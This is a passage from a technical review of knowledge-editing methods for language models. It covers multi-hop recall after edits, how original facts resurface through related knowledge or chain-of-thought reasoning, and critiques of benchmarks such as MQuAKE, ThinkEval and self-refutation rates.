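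*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) proposes a more selective method, IFMET, which adds a second edit computed from multi-hop prompts. In Yao and colleagues' reimplementation for Llama 3 8B, this second edit changed layers 17 to 20.

CaKE (Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing), Yao and colleagues' method, changes the training data instead of choosing particular layers to edit. If the edit makes a person a citizen of Japan, for example, the method first generates several plain statements of the new fact, then adds two kinds of exercise.

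- Some exercises describe the person indirectly. Three people wear red, blue and green clothes, and the model has to give the citizenship of the one in green. It must first identify the person, so it needs the new fact in its later layers.
- Others require another step after the new fact. A book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to name the page that mentions the person's country.

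The clothes and page numbers are arbitrary so that the exercises don't teach the model the other facts in the test questions. CaKE trains on all this with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them, in this case at every layer.

On one version of MQuAKE-CF, CaKE raised Llama 3 8B's multi-hop accuracy to 57.1%, compared with 15.5% for ROME, 36.5% for IFMET and 24.6% for LoRA trained on the plain facts. Scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about a point of the unedited model's. On Llama 3 70B, CaKE reached 63.3% and LoRA on the plain facts reached 50.2%, so CaKE's special exercises mattered less in the larger model.

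Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, try to find the circuit before editing it. Their method, MCircKE, takes a multi-hop prompt, such as one asking for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country, and a second prompt that replaces Santos with Lionel Messi. It then estimates how much each connection between two components contributes to the difference in the output:

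$$\phi(e) \approx (a_e - b_e)\cdot\frac{g_1 + g_2 + \cdots + g_m}{m}$$

Here a_e is the signal on connection e for the Santos prompt, and b_e is the signal for the Messi prompt. Each g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that signal, taken at one of m = 5 points on the way from the Messi prompt to the Santos prompt. The method keeps the connections with the largest scores (4,000 in GPT-2 Large) and trains LoRA corrections only for the weight matrices they involve. The standard version trains on only the edited fact.

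The circuits in GPT-2 Large roughly fit the account of separate stages. Zhao and colleagues found 54 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) with a measurable effect. Of these, 14 mainly affected the bridge entity, 9 mainly affected the final answer, and 31 affected both. The median layer was 23 for the first group and 31 for the second, out of 36 layers.

Restricting the edit to the circuit seems to help. In a test on 1,000 cases, MCircKE answered 67.7% of the multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 39.3% when training could change the whole network, 26.0% when it could change only the MLPs, and 15.1% with a random set of connections.

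The next table compares multi-hop accuracy on MQuAKE-CF-3K-v2. The results for the two Instruct models come from Yao and colleagues, and the others from Zhao and colleagues.

| Model | ROME | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 15.5% | 57.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.8% | 63.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.0% | 35.4% | 46.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | 15.0% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 12.5% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
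| GPT-J | 23.2% | 56.3% | 59.3% |

The two Qwen rows are hard to reconcile. CaKE is seven times as accurate as ROME in one and slightly less accurate in the other. The models are different versions of Qwen2.5 7B, and the prompts or training settings may also differ, but the reversal is a reason to distrust precise rankings of these methods.

MCircKE also has an advantage it might not have in practice, because it maps the circuit from a prompt that already joins the facts in the chain. Someone correcting a fact rarely knows which questions people will ask later. Zhao and colleagues found that circuits for different questions overlap more than chance would predict, so it may be possible to reuse them, but they did not test this.

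Both studies show that editing methods can fix much of the problem when a model answers directly. Neither tested its edits with a chain of thought, so it is unclear how much these edits would add when the model writes out its steps.

### When the chain itself breaks

If written steps bypass the layer problem, an edited model should score far higher than the 19.9% in the MQuAKE table. Hua and colleagues examined the chains of thought to find the reason for the low score. Their benchmark, ReCoE (Reasoning-based Counterfactual Editing), has 5,037 questions that require a model to compare, sort, count, add, subtract or find an extreme. One question is whether the Chicago Blackhawks or the Pittsburgh Penguins have won more Stanley Cups. The edits swap the two teams' records, so the right answer changes from the Blackhawks to the Penguins.

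They treat success as the product of two probabilities:

$$P'(\text{new answer} \mid Q) = P'(\text{new facts} \mid Q)\cdot P'(\text{new answer} \mid Q, \text{new facts})$$

where P′ belongs to the edited model and Q is the question. The first factor covers recall, and the second covers coherence, meaning whether the chain supports its answer. Recall also requires that the edit inserted the facts successfully, so there are three things to measure.

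Hua and colleagues edited the Tülu models, which are instruction-tuned versions of Llama. They compared MEMIT with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, and with putting the new facts in the prompt. An edit counted as successful if it made the new fact more probable than the original one or, when the new fact was already more probable, widened the gap. The language model Claude judged coherence. Accuracy is the share of answers that changed from the original answer to the new one, averaged over the six question types.

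| | QLoRA, 7B | QLoRA, 13B | MEMIT, 7B | MEMIT, 13B | Facts in prompt, 7B | Facts in prompt, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful edits | 98.1% | 95.7% | 48.2% | 45.3% | – | – |
| Coherent chains | 81.4% | 86.8% | 15.1% | 15.4% | – | – |
| Accuracy, direct | 8.2% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 9.8% | 24.7% | 27.8% |
| Accuracy, chain of thought | 14.0% | 11.5% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 31.3% | 44.7% |

Before editing, 87.4% of the 7B model's chains and 89.7% of the 13B model's were coherent.

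MEMIT damaged these models. It failed to insert more than half of the facts and made both the original and new versions much less probable. In the 7B model, it raised average perplexity, which is higher for less probable text, from 14.6 to 147.8 for the original facts and from 16.9 to 148.7 for the new ones. A model in this state can barely produce either version, so it hasn't gone back to the original fact.

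MEMIT may not always do so much harm. Hua and colleagues used it to insert many facts at once, and their facts often have long subjects or vague relations, which do not suit a method built around a subject's name. When Zhong and colleagues edited the facts for one question at a time on MQuAKE, chain of thought improved MEMIT's results.

The fall in MEMIT's accuracy with chain of thought also comes mostly from comparison questions. In the 7B model, accuracy on these fell from 34.4% to 3.6%, while accuracy on the other five types changed little. Many comparisons offer two choices, so a damaged model can get a direct answer right by luck, while an incoherent chain may never reach an answer. The two accuracy rows also seem to cover different questions. The percentages are consistent with counting only questions that the unedited model answered correctly with the same kind of prompt, which would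 leave fewer than 60 questions for direct answers in some categories.

QLoRA inserted nearly all the facts, and the models still reasoned coherently, so the main weakness was recall. Claude checked the statements in each chain against the new facts and found that most were about the right subject but many contradicted the edit. Chain of thought still raised average accuracy in all three model sizes. In the 33B model, accuracy rose from 6.7% to 12.5%, with gains on every type of question, while in the 7B model the whole gain came from comparison questions.

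The consistency check does not record what appeared in a chain in place of the new fact, so Hua and colleagues cannot tell how often it was the original one. Their perplexity figures make a return to the original facts plausible. With QLoRA, the 7B model learned the new facts without losing much of the original ones. The average perplexity of the new facts fell from 16.9 to 4.4, while that of the original facts rose only from 14.6 to 18.5.

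### What the edit leaves behind

In *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) argue that leftover knowledge of the original fact causes edited models to fail multi-hop questions. An edit may make "Biden" the top answer to "The President of the USA is" while "Obama" remains a strong candidate. The model can then answer "Michelle Obama" when asked about the president's wife. They call their remedy KELE (Knowledge Erasure for Large Language Model Editing).

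To test the idea, they measured how strongly a model still favours the original object after an edit. Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Their Retain Score compares the original object's logit, D_o, with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the logits:

$$\text{RS} = \frac{D_o - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In a test of GPT-J edited with ROME, MQuAKE questions were grouped by the total score of all the edited facts behind each question. The model gave the original answer more often and the new answer less often in groups with higher totals.

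This is a correlation, and other factors could contribute to it. Because the scores are added together, questions with more edits get higher totals, and those questions are probably harder anyway. A well-known fact might also leave a stronger trace and be easier to reason with in its original form. The remedy is a better test because it changes the trace directly.

KELE follows ROME but adds a term to the objective used to find the new value vector:

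$$\mathcal{L}_e = \max(0,\; D_o - D_k)$$

where D_k is the k-th highest logit. The term pushes the original object down only until it leaves the top few candidates, because pushing it further could disturb the rest of the model. (Read literally, the term is always zero for k = 1, the best setting for GPT-J. Zhang and colleagues also tried k = 0, so they presumably count from zero.)

They then counted new and original answers separately. The table shows GPT-J's results on MQuAKE. "Direct" means the worked examples gave answers without reasoning, and "CoT" means they included step-by-step reasoning.

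| Editor | New answer, direct | New answer, CoT | Original answer, direct | Original answer, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 8.9% | 22.0% | 55.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 5.6% | 11.5% | 20.3% | 53.4% |
| ROME | 8.7% | 27.5% | 13.6% | 28.7% |
| MEMIT | 5.5% | 18.1% | 19.4% | 43.0% |
| KELE | 15.4% | 43.2% | 10.4% | 19.5% |

Compared with direct prompting, chain of thought increased both kinds of answer. With ROME, new answers tripled and original answers doubled. The model became better at following a chain of facts to its end, whichever version of the fact it used. Reasoning still helped these edits on average, as new answers rose from 39% to 49% of the two kinds combined with ROME, and from 22% to 30% with MEMIT.

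With chain of thought, original answers from before the edit account for about 40% of ROME's wrong answers and just over half of MEMIT's. The effect of chain of thought depends on the model. It made almost no difference in the smaller GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, which gave the new answer 11.7% of the time without it and 11.8% with it.

With chain of thought on GPT-J, KELE raised the rate of new answers by almost 16 points over ROME and lowered the rate of original answers by about 9. Its specificity on CounterFact was slightly lower, at 76.4% versus 78.9% for ROME. The gains on GPT-2 XL were much smaller, at under 3 points for new answers with chain of thought.

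Erasure may not fully explain the GPT-J result. KELE edited layer 12 on MQuAKE, while Zhang and colleagues ran ROME with its original settings, which edit layer 5. The choice of layer can greatly affect multi-hop accuracy. Tests that varied only k provide stronger evidence. As k increased, original answers became steadily rarer, as the hypothesis predicts. But new answers stopped increasing after k = 1 in GPT-J and k = 4 in GPT-2 XL, so removing the original fact doesn't by itself make a model use the new one.

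A model can also give the original answer without recalling the original fact. It might have learned a direct association between the start and end of the chain, such as between the Eiffel Tower and French, and skipped the steps in between. Yao and colleagues tested questions that Llama 3 8B could answer by such a shortcut. When they edited the first fact with AlphaEdit, about 65% of the answers changed to the new one, so shortcuts can explain some original answers but probably not most.

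Zhang and colleagues' examples are direct answers, not chains of thought. Asked about the child of Feluda's creator, the ROME-edited model gave the original answer, "India". The KELE-edited model gave the new answer, "Japan", but continued, "Feluda is the most popular mystery novel in Japan." That sentence has nothing to do with Satyajit Ray's child, so even this success is weak evidence that the model used the edited fact. KELE's erasure also only makes the original object, "Sandip Ray", less likely after the edited prompt, "Satyajit Ray's child is". It does not target other facts the model may have stored about Sandip Ray, such as who his father is.

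## Deriving the original fact from related facts that were not edited

An edited model may still know other facts that imply the original one, such as who Sandip Ray's father is, and work back from there. The Eiffel Tower could return to Paris in a similar way, even if the edit to Rome removed every direct association between the tower and Paris:

1. The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars.
2. The Champ de Mars is in Paris.
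3. So the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

The edit changed neither premise, and the inference is valid. The original fact is the conclusion here, whereas in MQuAKE's questions the edited fact is a premise. Reasoning in steps could make the original fact more likely to return this way, because if the model's output includes the Champ de Mars as background, the first premise is then in its context.

Researchers had already described this problem in unlearning, which aims to make a model forget a fact without replacing it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial if the model loses the target fact but keeps others that logically imply it. Deep unlearning also removes enough of those other facts to block the deduction, and ideally no more. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that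 Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still knows that both are children of Arthur and Molly. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tests for this problem by extracting the related facts a model holds and having a second model judge how much of the forgotten fact they reveal.

### How ThinkEval tests for recovery

*ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) applies the idea to knowledge editing, calling a fact deep edited up to n steps if no sequence of n or fewer reasoning steps leads from the model's remaining knowledge back to the original fact. The Eiffel Tower edit could pass this test for n = 1, because the model answers "Rome" when asked directly, but fail it for n = 2, because the model can infer "Paris" from the tower's location on the Champ de Mars.

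They map an unedited model's knowledge of related facts to find the possible routes to the original fact. Their main example is an edit that changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny.

1. They ask the model where Harry Potter studied and check that its answer contains "Hogwarts".
2. They ask again with a chain-of-thought prompt, so that the model also writes down related facts, such as Harry's house, Gryffindor.
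3. The model turns each statement into a triple. People then delete false or irrelevant triples and add missing ones.
4. Each new triple becomes a new question, and the cycle repeats. The triples gradually form a graph, and every path of up to five steps from Harry Potter to Hogwarts becomes a list of questions.

One list asks who Harry's schoolmates were (Ron Weasley), which house Ron is in (Gryffindor) and which school Gryffindor belongs to (Hogwarts). The edited model answers these questions one at a time. The second question names Ron regardless of the model's first answer, much as teacher forcing supplies the correct preceding tokens. Chain of thought therefore helps to build the test, but the edited model doesn't have to work out which facts to connect or draw the conclusion itself. The results show whether the model still gives the facts needed to derive the original one, but they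 don't measure how often it combines those facts when it reasons freely.

The main score is Indirect Fact Recovery (IFR). For a list i with n_i questions, let p_ij be the probability that the unedited model gives the original answer to question j, and p′_ij the same probability after the edit. Then

$$R_i = \prod_{j=1}^{n_i} p_{ij}, \qquad R'_i = \prod_{j=1}^{n_i} p'_{ij}, \qquad \text{IFR} = \frac{\sum_i (R'_i/R_i)/\sqrt{n_i}}{\sum_i 1/\sqrt{n_i}}$$

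The square roots give shorter chains more weight, and the score leaves out chains that the unedited model could not complete. In an illustration by Baser and colleagues, the three probabilities fall from 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90 to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85. Their product falls from 0.69 to 0.48, so the chain keeps about 69% of its original strength.

The second score, Preservation, averages p′/p over the single facts in the graph whose subject is not the edited one. A good edit should have low IFR and high Preservation.

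However, some paths don't imply the original fact, because Baser and colleagues keep a path if it plausibly suggests the relation. One path runs from the animator Ward Kimball to Jiminy Cricket, then to *Pinocchio*, and then to Disney, the film's producer. This is decent evidence that Disney employed Kimball but doesn't prove it. If an edit gave Kimball a different employer, every fact in the path could stay true.

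### Recovery and preservation

In the Harry Potter case, Baser and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit. The edit succeeded by the usual measure, but 80 of the 100 chains still led to Hogwarts at least some of the time. IFR was 0.200 for the direct question, compared with 0.814 for two-step chains, 0.736 for three-step chains and 0.402 for five-step chains.

They report an overall IFR of 0.780 for this case, which looks too high because applying their formula to the results for each chain length gives about 0.63. The same calculation reproduces AlphaEdit's overall score on the full benchmark, so the problem seems limited to the case study.

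The full benchmark, KnowGIC, has 1,406 chains, but only 24 are direct questions. All the reported success rates for edits are multiples of 1/24, so the results are probably based on 24 edits. The table compares AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME with RECT and PRUNE, two methods that limit how much an edit disturbs the weights.

| Editor | Llama 3 8B: IFR | Llama 3 8B: Preservation | Qwen2.5 7B: IFR | Qwen2.5 7B: Preservation | GPT-2 XL: IFR | GPT-2 XL: Preservation |
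|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.509 | 0.890 | 0.496 | 0.869 | 0.461 | 0.663 |
| MEMIT | 0.550 | 0.857 | 0.577 | 0.859 | 0.484 | 0.683 |
| RECT | 0.487 | 0.823 | 0.569 | 0.851 | 0.516 | 0.689 |
| PRUNE | 0.187 | 0.696 | 0.514 | 0.765 | 0.211 | 0.587 |
| ROME | 0.134 | 0.685 | 0.332 | 0.669 | 0.196 | 0.500 |

No editor did well on both scores. ROME had the lowest IFR on all three models, but it also had the lowest Preservation. General damage could explain most of its low IFR. If each link in Llama 3 survived at ROME's average rate of 0.685 and the losses were independent, a three-step chain would keep 32% of its strength and a five-step chain 15%. The measured values were 22% and 6%. A low IFR alone doesn't show that an edit was clean, because a model that had forgotten everything would also have an IFR of zero.

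The two scores also conflict by design. "Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts" counts towards Preservation because its subject isn't Harry, but it also helps to complete chains that raise IFR. An editor could still get a perfect score on both by breaking the first link of every chain, since Preservation ignores facts about the edited subject. For Harry, the editor would have to remove the model's knowledge of his house, schoolmates and teachers.

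The scores for Qwen2.5 are less reliable because Baser and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to extract the facts for the benchmark. Unedited Qwen2.5 answered only 81% of the questions correctly. The ratios are also sensitive to chance when a model rarely gives the original answer before the edit. If it gives that answer once in five tries before the edit and twice in five afterwards, the chain's score doubles.

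In a repeat of the test on 100 chains, with three paraphrases of each fact, ROME and PRUNE again had much lower IFR than the other editors on Llama 3 and GPT-2 XL. But RECT went from the third-highest IFR on Llama 3 to the highest, at 0.894, so the exact ranking of the editors is not very reliable.

In-context editing leaves all the neighbouring facts in the weights, and it didn't reliably prevent recovery either. With IKE, which adds demonstrations to the prompt, IFR was 0.756 on Llama 3 but 0.247 on Qwen2.5.

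Newer and larger models show the same trade-off in unlearning. Wang and colleagues tried to make Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B forget 100 facts about Harry Potter's world. For each target fact, they searched for paths of other facts that support it. They then compared unlearning only the target, the target plus every supporting fact, and the target plus a minimum cut, which is the lowest-weight set of supporting facts that breaks every path they found. A fact has a higher weight if the model is more confident in it.

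The next table gives their results for one unlearning method, which makes the unwanted facts less likely while training the model on facts it should keep. "Paths broken" measures how much the supporting paths weakened. It is 1 if every path is broken and 0 if the paths are as strong as before on average. It can be negative if the model becomes more confident in the supporting facts. "Neighbours kept" is the share of answers about other nearby facts that stayed the same.

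| What the model unlearns | Gemma 4: paths broken | Gemma 4: neighbours kept | Qwen3.5: paths broken | Qwen3.5: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

The minimum cut worked well on Qwen3.5 and was a weaker compromise on Gemma 4. Like Baser and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tested the supporting facts separately and didn't ask the model to derive the target from them. Their task was also easier than editing, because forgetting a fact doesn't require a replacement that fits with the rest of the model's knowledge.

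### Which neighbouring facts should change

Both studies treat a surviving path to the original fact as a failure, which assumes that a good edit should change some of the neighbouring facts. But a counterfactual edit rarely determines which ones. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, at least three situations are possible:

- Someone moved the tower. The Champ de Mars is still in Paris but no longer has a tower, and the tower's history in Paris remains true.
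- Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower in Rome. The Champ de Mars never had it, and much of the tower's history is different.
- The Champ de Mars is in Rome too, and the tower still stands on it.

All three of these make "Rome" the right answer to the edited prompt, but they remove the contradiction by changing different facts. The Louvre is in Paris in all three, so a locality test about the Louvre can't distinguish them.

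*EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu et al., 2024) formalizes this problem. It uses the term "deduction anchor" for the old facts that are held fixed during an edit. Given an anchor K_A and an edit E, the model should accept everything that follows from K_A ∪ E and give up whatever contradicts it. The paper shows that neither extreme choice of anchor works. With an empty anchor, the model can't conclude that the tower, now in Rome, is in Italy, because that requires the fact that Rome is in Italy. The opposite extreme keeps every old fact that doesn't by itself contradict the edit. "The tower stands on the Champ de Mars" and "the Champ de Mars is in Paris" would both be kept, but together they contradict the edit.

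Liu and colleagues' remedy is to describe an event instead of giving a bare triple. A report that engineers took the tower apart and rebuilt it in Rome would imply that the tower moved and the park did not. With such descriptions in the prompt, Llama 2 7B Chat was generally more certain of its answers to related questions than when the prompt contained only the new fact. This comparison did not measure whether the answers were correct, and a description can still leave some questions unanswered.

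*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) connects the difficulty to belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs in response to new information. If Obama and Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but people can disagree about which world that is. Another approach is to give up the beliefs that explain and inform the least. The minimum cut is a crude version of this approach that measures a belief's value by the model's confidence in it.

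Even when it is clear how related facts should change, an edit may not change them. Hase and colleagues trained an 83-million-parameter model on sentences about an invented world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where a person was educated affects their probable occupation. This let them calculate exactly what a rational agent would believe after each edit. The edited model always gave the new fact when asked for it. But when the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. The model was tiny and answered without a chain of thought, so this result is little evidence about current models. But it shows that poor results on related facts aren't always due to ambiguity about what an edit should change.

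Edits that record real changes are easier to interpret, because we can check which facts changed. But a triple usually has no date. When an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the model should no longer say that Johnson lives at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's residence. It should still be able to say that Johnson was prime minister in 2020 and whom he appointed to his cabinet. An editor that erased every link between the office and Johnson would also erase these true facts about the past.

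### When recovery is an error

Whether a recovery is an error depends on both which facts the model used and what it concluded. The table applies this to invented cases.

| Edit | Conclusion in the chain of thought | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower: Paris → Rome | The tower is on the Champ de Mars, which is in Paris, so it is in Paris. | An error, because it contradicts the edit, although the inference is valid |
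| Eiffel Tower: Paris → Rome | The tower stood in Paris in 1889. | Sound if someone moved the tower, an error if it was always in Rome |
| Harry Potter's school: Hogwarts → Ilvermorny | Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts. | Sound, because it says nothing about where Harry studied |
| Prime minister: Johnson → Sunak | Johnson was prime minister in 2020. | Sound |
| Prime minister: Johnson → Sunak | Johnson lives at 10 Downing Street, so he is prime minister. | An error, because the premise is out of date |

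In the first case, the model's reasoning is arguably better than the edit. Hase and colleagues point out that edits come without a source or supporting evidence. A careful person who knew dozens of facts placing the tower in Paris would reject one unsupported sentence placing it in Rome. The edit has still failed, because the developer wanted the model to use the new fact, but the cause is the related facts left unedited rather than the model's logic. The Downing Street case is more serious in practice, because the same kind of valid inference gives users a false answer.

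## Stating the new fact and then rejecting it

An edited model can also return to the original fact after stating the new one. After an edit that made Australia the birthplace of cricket, Qwen2.5 7B first named Australia when asked about the game's origin. It then wrote that the game actually came from England and gave England as its final answer.

Self-refutation, in which a model states the new fact and then rejects it, is a different failure from never producing the new fact. It weakens the main argument for step-by-step reasoning, which is that later steps build on the new fact once the model has written it down.

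Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) described this behaviour early, in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*. They took 50 counterfactual edits that MEMIT had successfully made to Llama 2 7B Chat. GPT-4 chatted with the edited model about related topics without revealing the new answer, and human annotators read the conversations. In 38% of them, the model gave the new answer, took it back and returned to the original. In another 22%, it took the new answer back but settled on neither. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of the novel *Misery*, and the model became confused about who wrote it when the conversation turned to his work as a biologist. Huang and colleagues saw a similar sequence in reasoning models that take images, which acknowledged the edited fact and then gave the answer that matched the picture.

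### The self-refutation rate

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, turned this behaviour into a measure. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads each response and checks three things:

1. The response asserts the new fact as true.
2. It later denies the new fact explicitly, with words such as "incorrect" or "is not".
3. It does not return to the new fact as its final answer.

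A response counts as self-refuting only if it meets all three conditions. This excludes a response that mentions the new fact only to explain why it is wrong, or one that wavers and then recovers.

A model can reject the new fact without stating the original one. One edit credits *The Unforgettable Fire*, an album by U2, to ABBA. A model edited with MEMIT named ABBA, called that incorrect, and then gave "The Final Countdown" by the Swedish band Europe as the right song. This counts as self-refutation even though the original fact did not resurface, so the self-refutation rate does not directly measure how often original facts return.

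Other cases are hard to classify. In an example from AlphaEdit, the edit changes the sport associated with "halfback" from American football to association football, although both sports use the term. The model chose association football, wrote that the correct answer should be American football, and then added that halfbacks are more common in association football. Li and colleagues present this as a self-refutation, but the last remark could also be read as a return to the edited answer.

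They test each edit with two kinds of prompt, always about the edited fact alone:

- The direct question asks for the fact and adds "Let's think step by step."
- The multiple-choice probe shows the original and new answers as options and asks the model to describe the subject, as in "Tell me about cricket first, and then answer." Variants swap the two options or ask for the answer before the description.

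The self-refutation rate (SRR) is then

$$\text{SRR} = \frac{|\mathcal{E}|}{|\mathcal{D}|}$$

where D is the set of edits whose new fact the model asserted in reply to a direct question, and E is the set of those edits with at least one self-refuting response to either kind of prompt. Restricting D in this way prevents an editor from getting a low rate just by failing to insert facts.

The measure is strict because an edit counts as self-refuting if at least one response refutes the new fact. Suppose an edit gets one direct question and four multiple-choice variants, and each response has a 10% chance of refuting the new fact. If the responses were independent, the edit would have a 41% chance of counting as self-refuting. The real figure would be lower because responses about the same edit tend to agree, but the rate is still a share of edits, not of individual responses.

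The measure is also lenient because it does not count responses that pick the original answer without asserting the new one. A low rate is therefore not enough to show that an edit worked. One incomplete version of Li and colleagues' training method had a rate of 0.9% on Llama 3.1 8B, but its hop-wise accuracy was 10.9%, about half that of the unedited model.

### Rates for six editing methods

The next table gives the self-refutation rates for edits from MQuAKE's counterfactual questions, with separate columns for two-, three- and four-step questions. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that gives more trainable parameters to the weight matrices that seem to need them. EMMET applies ROME's exact constraint to many facts at once. Both models are the instruction-tuned versions.

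| Editor | Llama 3.1 8B: two | Llama 3.1 8B: three | Llama 3.1 8B: four | Qwen2.5 7B: two | Qwen2.5 7B: three | Qwen2.5 7B: four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 47.3% | 45.1% | 57.6% | 29.2% | 33.8% | 42.0% |
| MEMIT | 24.2% | 25.9% | 40.8% | 29.4% | 26.6% | 33.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 29.4% | 30.6% | 37.9% | 30.8% | 36.4% | 44.7% |
| EMMET | 22.9% | 39.2% | 41.9% | 25.9% | 42.0% | 37.7% |
| WISE | 19.3% | 20.0% | 30.8% | 74.5% | 84.8% | 50.0% |
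| CaKE | 14.3% | 15.0% | 13.9% | 28.6% | 45.1% | 32.1% |

With every editor, the model refuted a substantial share of the edits at least once. The rates vary greatly, and the same editor can do well on one model and badly on the other. WISE, for example, had the second-lowest rates on Llama and the highest on Qwen. Some of its failures on Qwen look more like broken text than a conflict between the original and new facts. In one case, the model repeats the name of the Israeli president Isaac Herzog several times, apologizes for the repetition, and eventually names his predecessor, Reuven Rivlin.

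CaKE's result on Qwen is the most surprising. On three-step questions, its multi-hop accuracy was 80.5%, four times that of the next-best editor in the table, but its self-refutation rate was 45.1%. Both can be true because the tests are scored differently. A multi-hop question is scored as correct if the model answers any one of three phrasings correctly, while a single bad response is enough for an edit to be scored as self-refuting. The multi-hop questions also don't display the original answer. In the same setting, CaKE got 83.8% of single steps right when asked directly, so many of the refutations probably came from the multiple-choice probe.

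A model edited with CaKE can bluntly reject the new fact. Given two options for cricket's origin, the edited model wrote that the game began in Australia, then that the correct answer was England, which it called Australia's neighbour. A high multi-hop score doesn't guarantee that the model will stick to the new fact when the original one appears beside it.

### How much the multiple-choice probe primes the original answer

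The multiple-choice probe raises the rates considerably. On Llama, rates for the five editors other than WISE ranged from 4.1% to 29.3% with direct questions alone, and from 14.3% to 47.3% with both kinds of prompt.

The probe changes two things at once. It prompts the model to describe the subject, which may bring up related facts that support the original one, and it includes the original answer as an option. A model that could no longer produce "England" unaided might still select it as the better option.

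Ma and colleagues provide some evidence about the first of these changes. They removed the original answer from the subject's Wikipedia profile and put the profile before the edited prompt. In Llama 2 7B Chat edited with MEMIT, the new answer appeared in 81.2% of responses, down from 99.9%, and the original answer appeared in 14.5%. With ROME, the new answer appeared in 55.7% of responses and the original in 26.3%. Background about the subject can therefore bring back the original answer even when the prompt doesn't contain it.

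They also challenged the edited models with two prompts, one that doubted the new answer and one that objected to it and suggested the original. With these prompts, the new answer appeared in only 24.2% of responses from MEMIT-edited models and the original in 33.9%. However, a challenge pressures the model to back down in a way that a neutral pair of options doesn't, so we can't tell from these results how much the printed option matters by itself. Asking for a description without giving options would help separate the effects, as would offering a choice between the new answer and an unrelated wrong one.

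Li and colleagues acknowledge that their probe is adversarial. They designed it to reveal how brittle an edit is and do not claim that edits fail this often in simple contexts. The combined rate helps show whether the original fact can still overturn an edit. The direct-question rate is a better guide to what happens when nobody mentions the original fact, although real users sometimes do.

### The forced-opening experiment

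Li and colleagues use these results to argue against overwriting facts at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Edited models often state a new fact and then deny it.
2. The cause could be damage from the editing algorithm, or it could be the insertion of an isolated fact into a model whose other knowledge stays the same.
3. To separate the two, take an unedited model and force its response to begin with "The answer is" and the new answer. Its weights are undamaged and it always states the new fact, so it behaves as a perfect overwriting edit would.
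4. This model refutes the new fact even more often than the edited ones do, in up to 95.6% of cases (on Qwen2.5 7B).
5. Damage is therefore not the cause, and better overwriting algorithms can help only a little.
6. A story that explains the change lowers the 95.6% to 6.6%, so an edit should also teach the model why the fact changed.

The third step is the weak one. An unedited model still has the original fact intact. One forced opening names James Henry Breasted, an Egyptologist who died in 1935, as the founder of Singularity University, which opened in 2008. Qwen's continuation stated that this was inaccurate, explained who Breasted was, and named Peter Diamandis and Ray Kurzweil as the founders. The opening contradicted the fact stored in the model's weights, and the model corrected it.

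Models do this without any connection to knowledge editing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, for example by making the model begin with the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. He then measured a "blind spot", which is the proportion by which accuracy falls when the error is in the model's own response:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's response}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

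The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 models and three sets of problems, so most models often let their own false openings stand. But on the easiest questions, it was 82.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and only 18% for Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen recovered from its own false openings about 82% as often as from the same errors in a user's message. Given this habit, we should expect a high refutation rate on Qwen even without an edit. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also found that every model tested, including ordinary models such as Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, could correct errors inserted into its own mathematical reasoning.

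We can state the gap in the argument more exactly by splitting a response to a question q into its opening and the rest:

$$p(\text{response} \mid q) = p(\text{opening} \mid q)\cdot p(\text{rest} \mid q, \text{opening})$$

Forcing the opening sets the first factor to 1 and leaves the second as it was before the edit. The experiment therefore represents a perfect edit only if editing changes nothing after the opening. A complete edit would change the second factor too, because a model that had really replaced Paris with Rome would have no basis for rejecting Rome in its next sentence.

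Li and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, replying that existing editors mostly teach a shortcut from the question to the new answer and leave the model's other knowledge unchanged, so an unedited model is a fair substitute for an edited one. They also soften their conclusion in an appendix, saying that the experiment does not definitively invalidate all methods that edit parameters.

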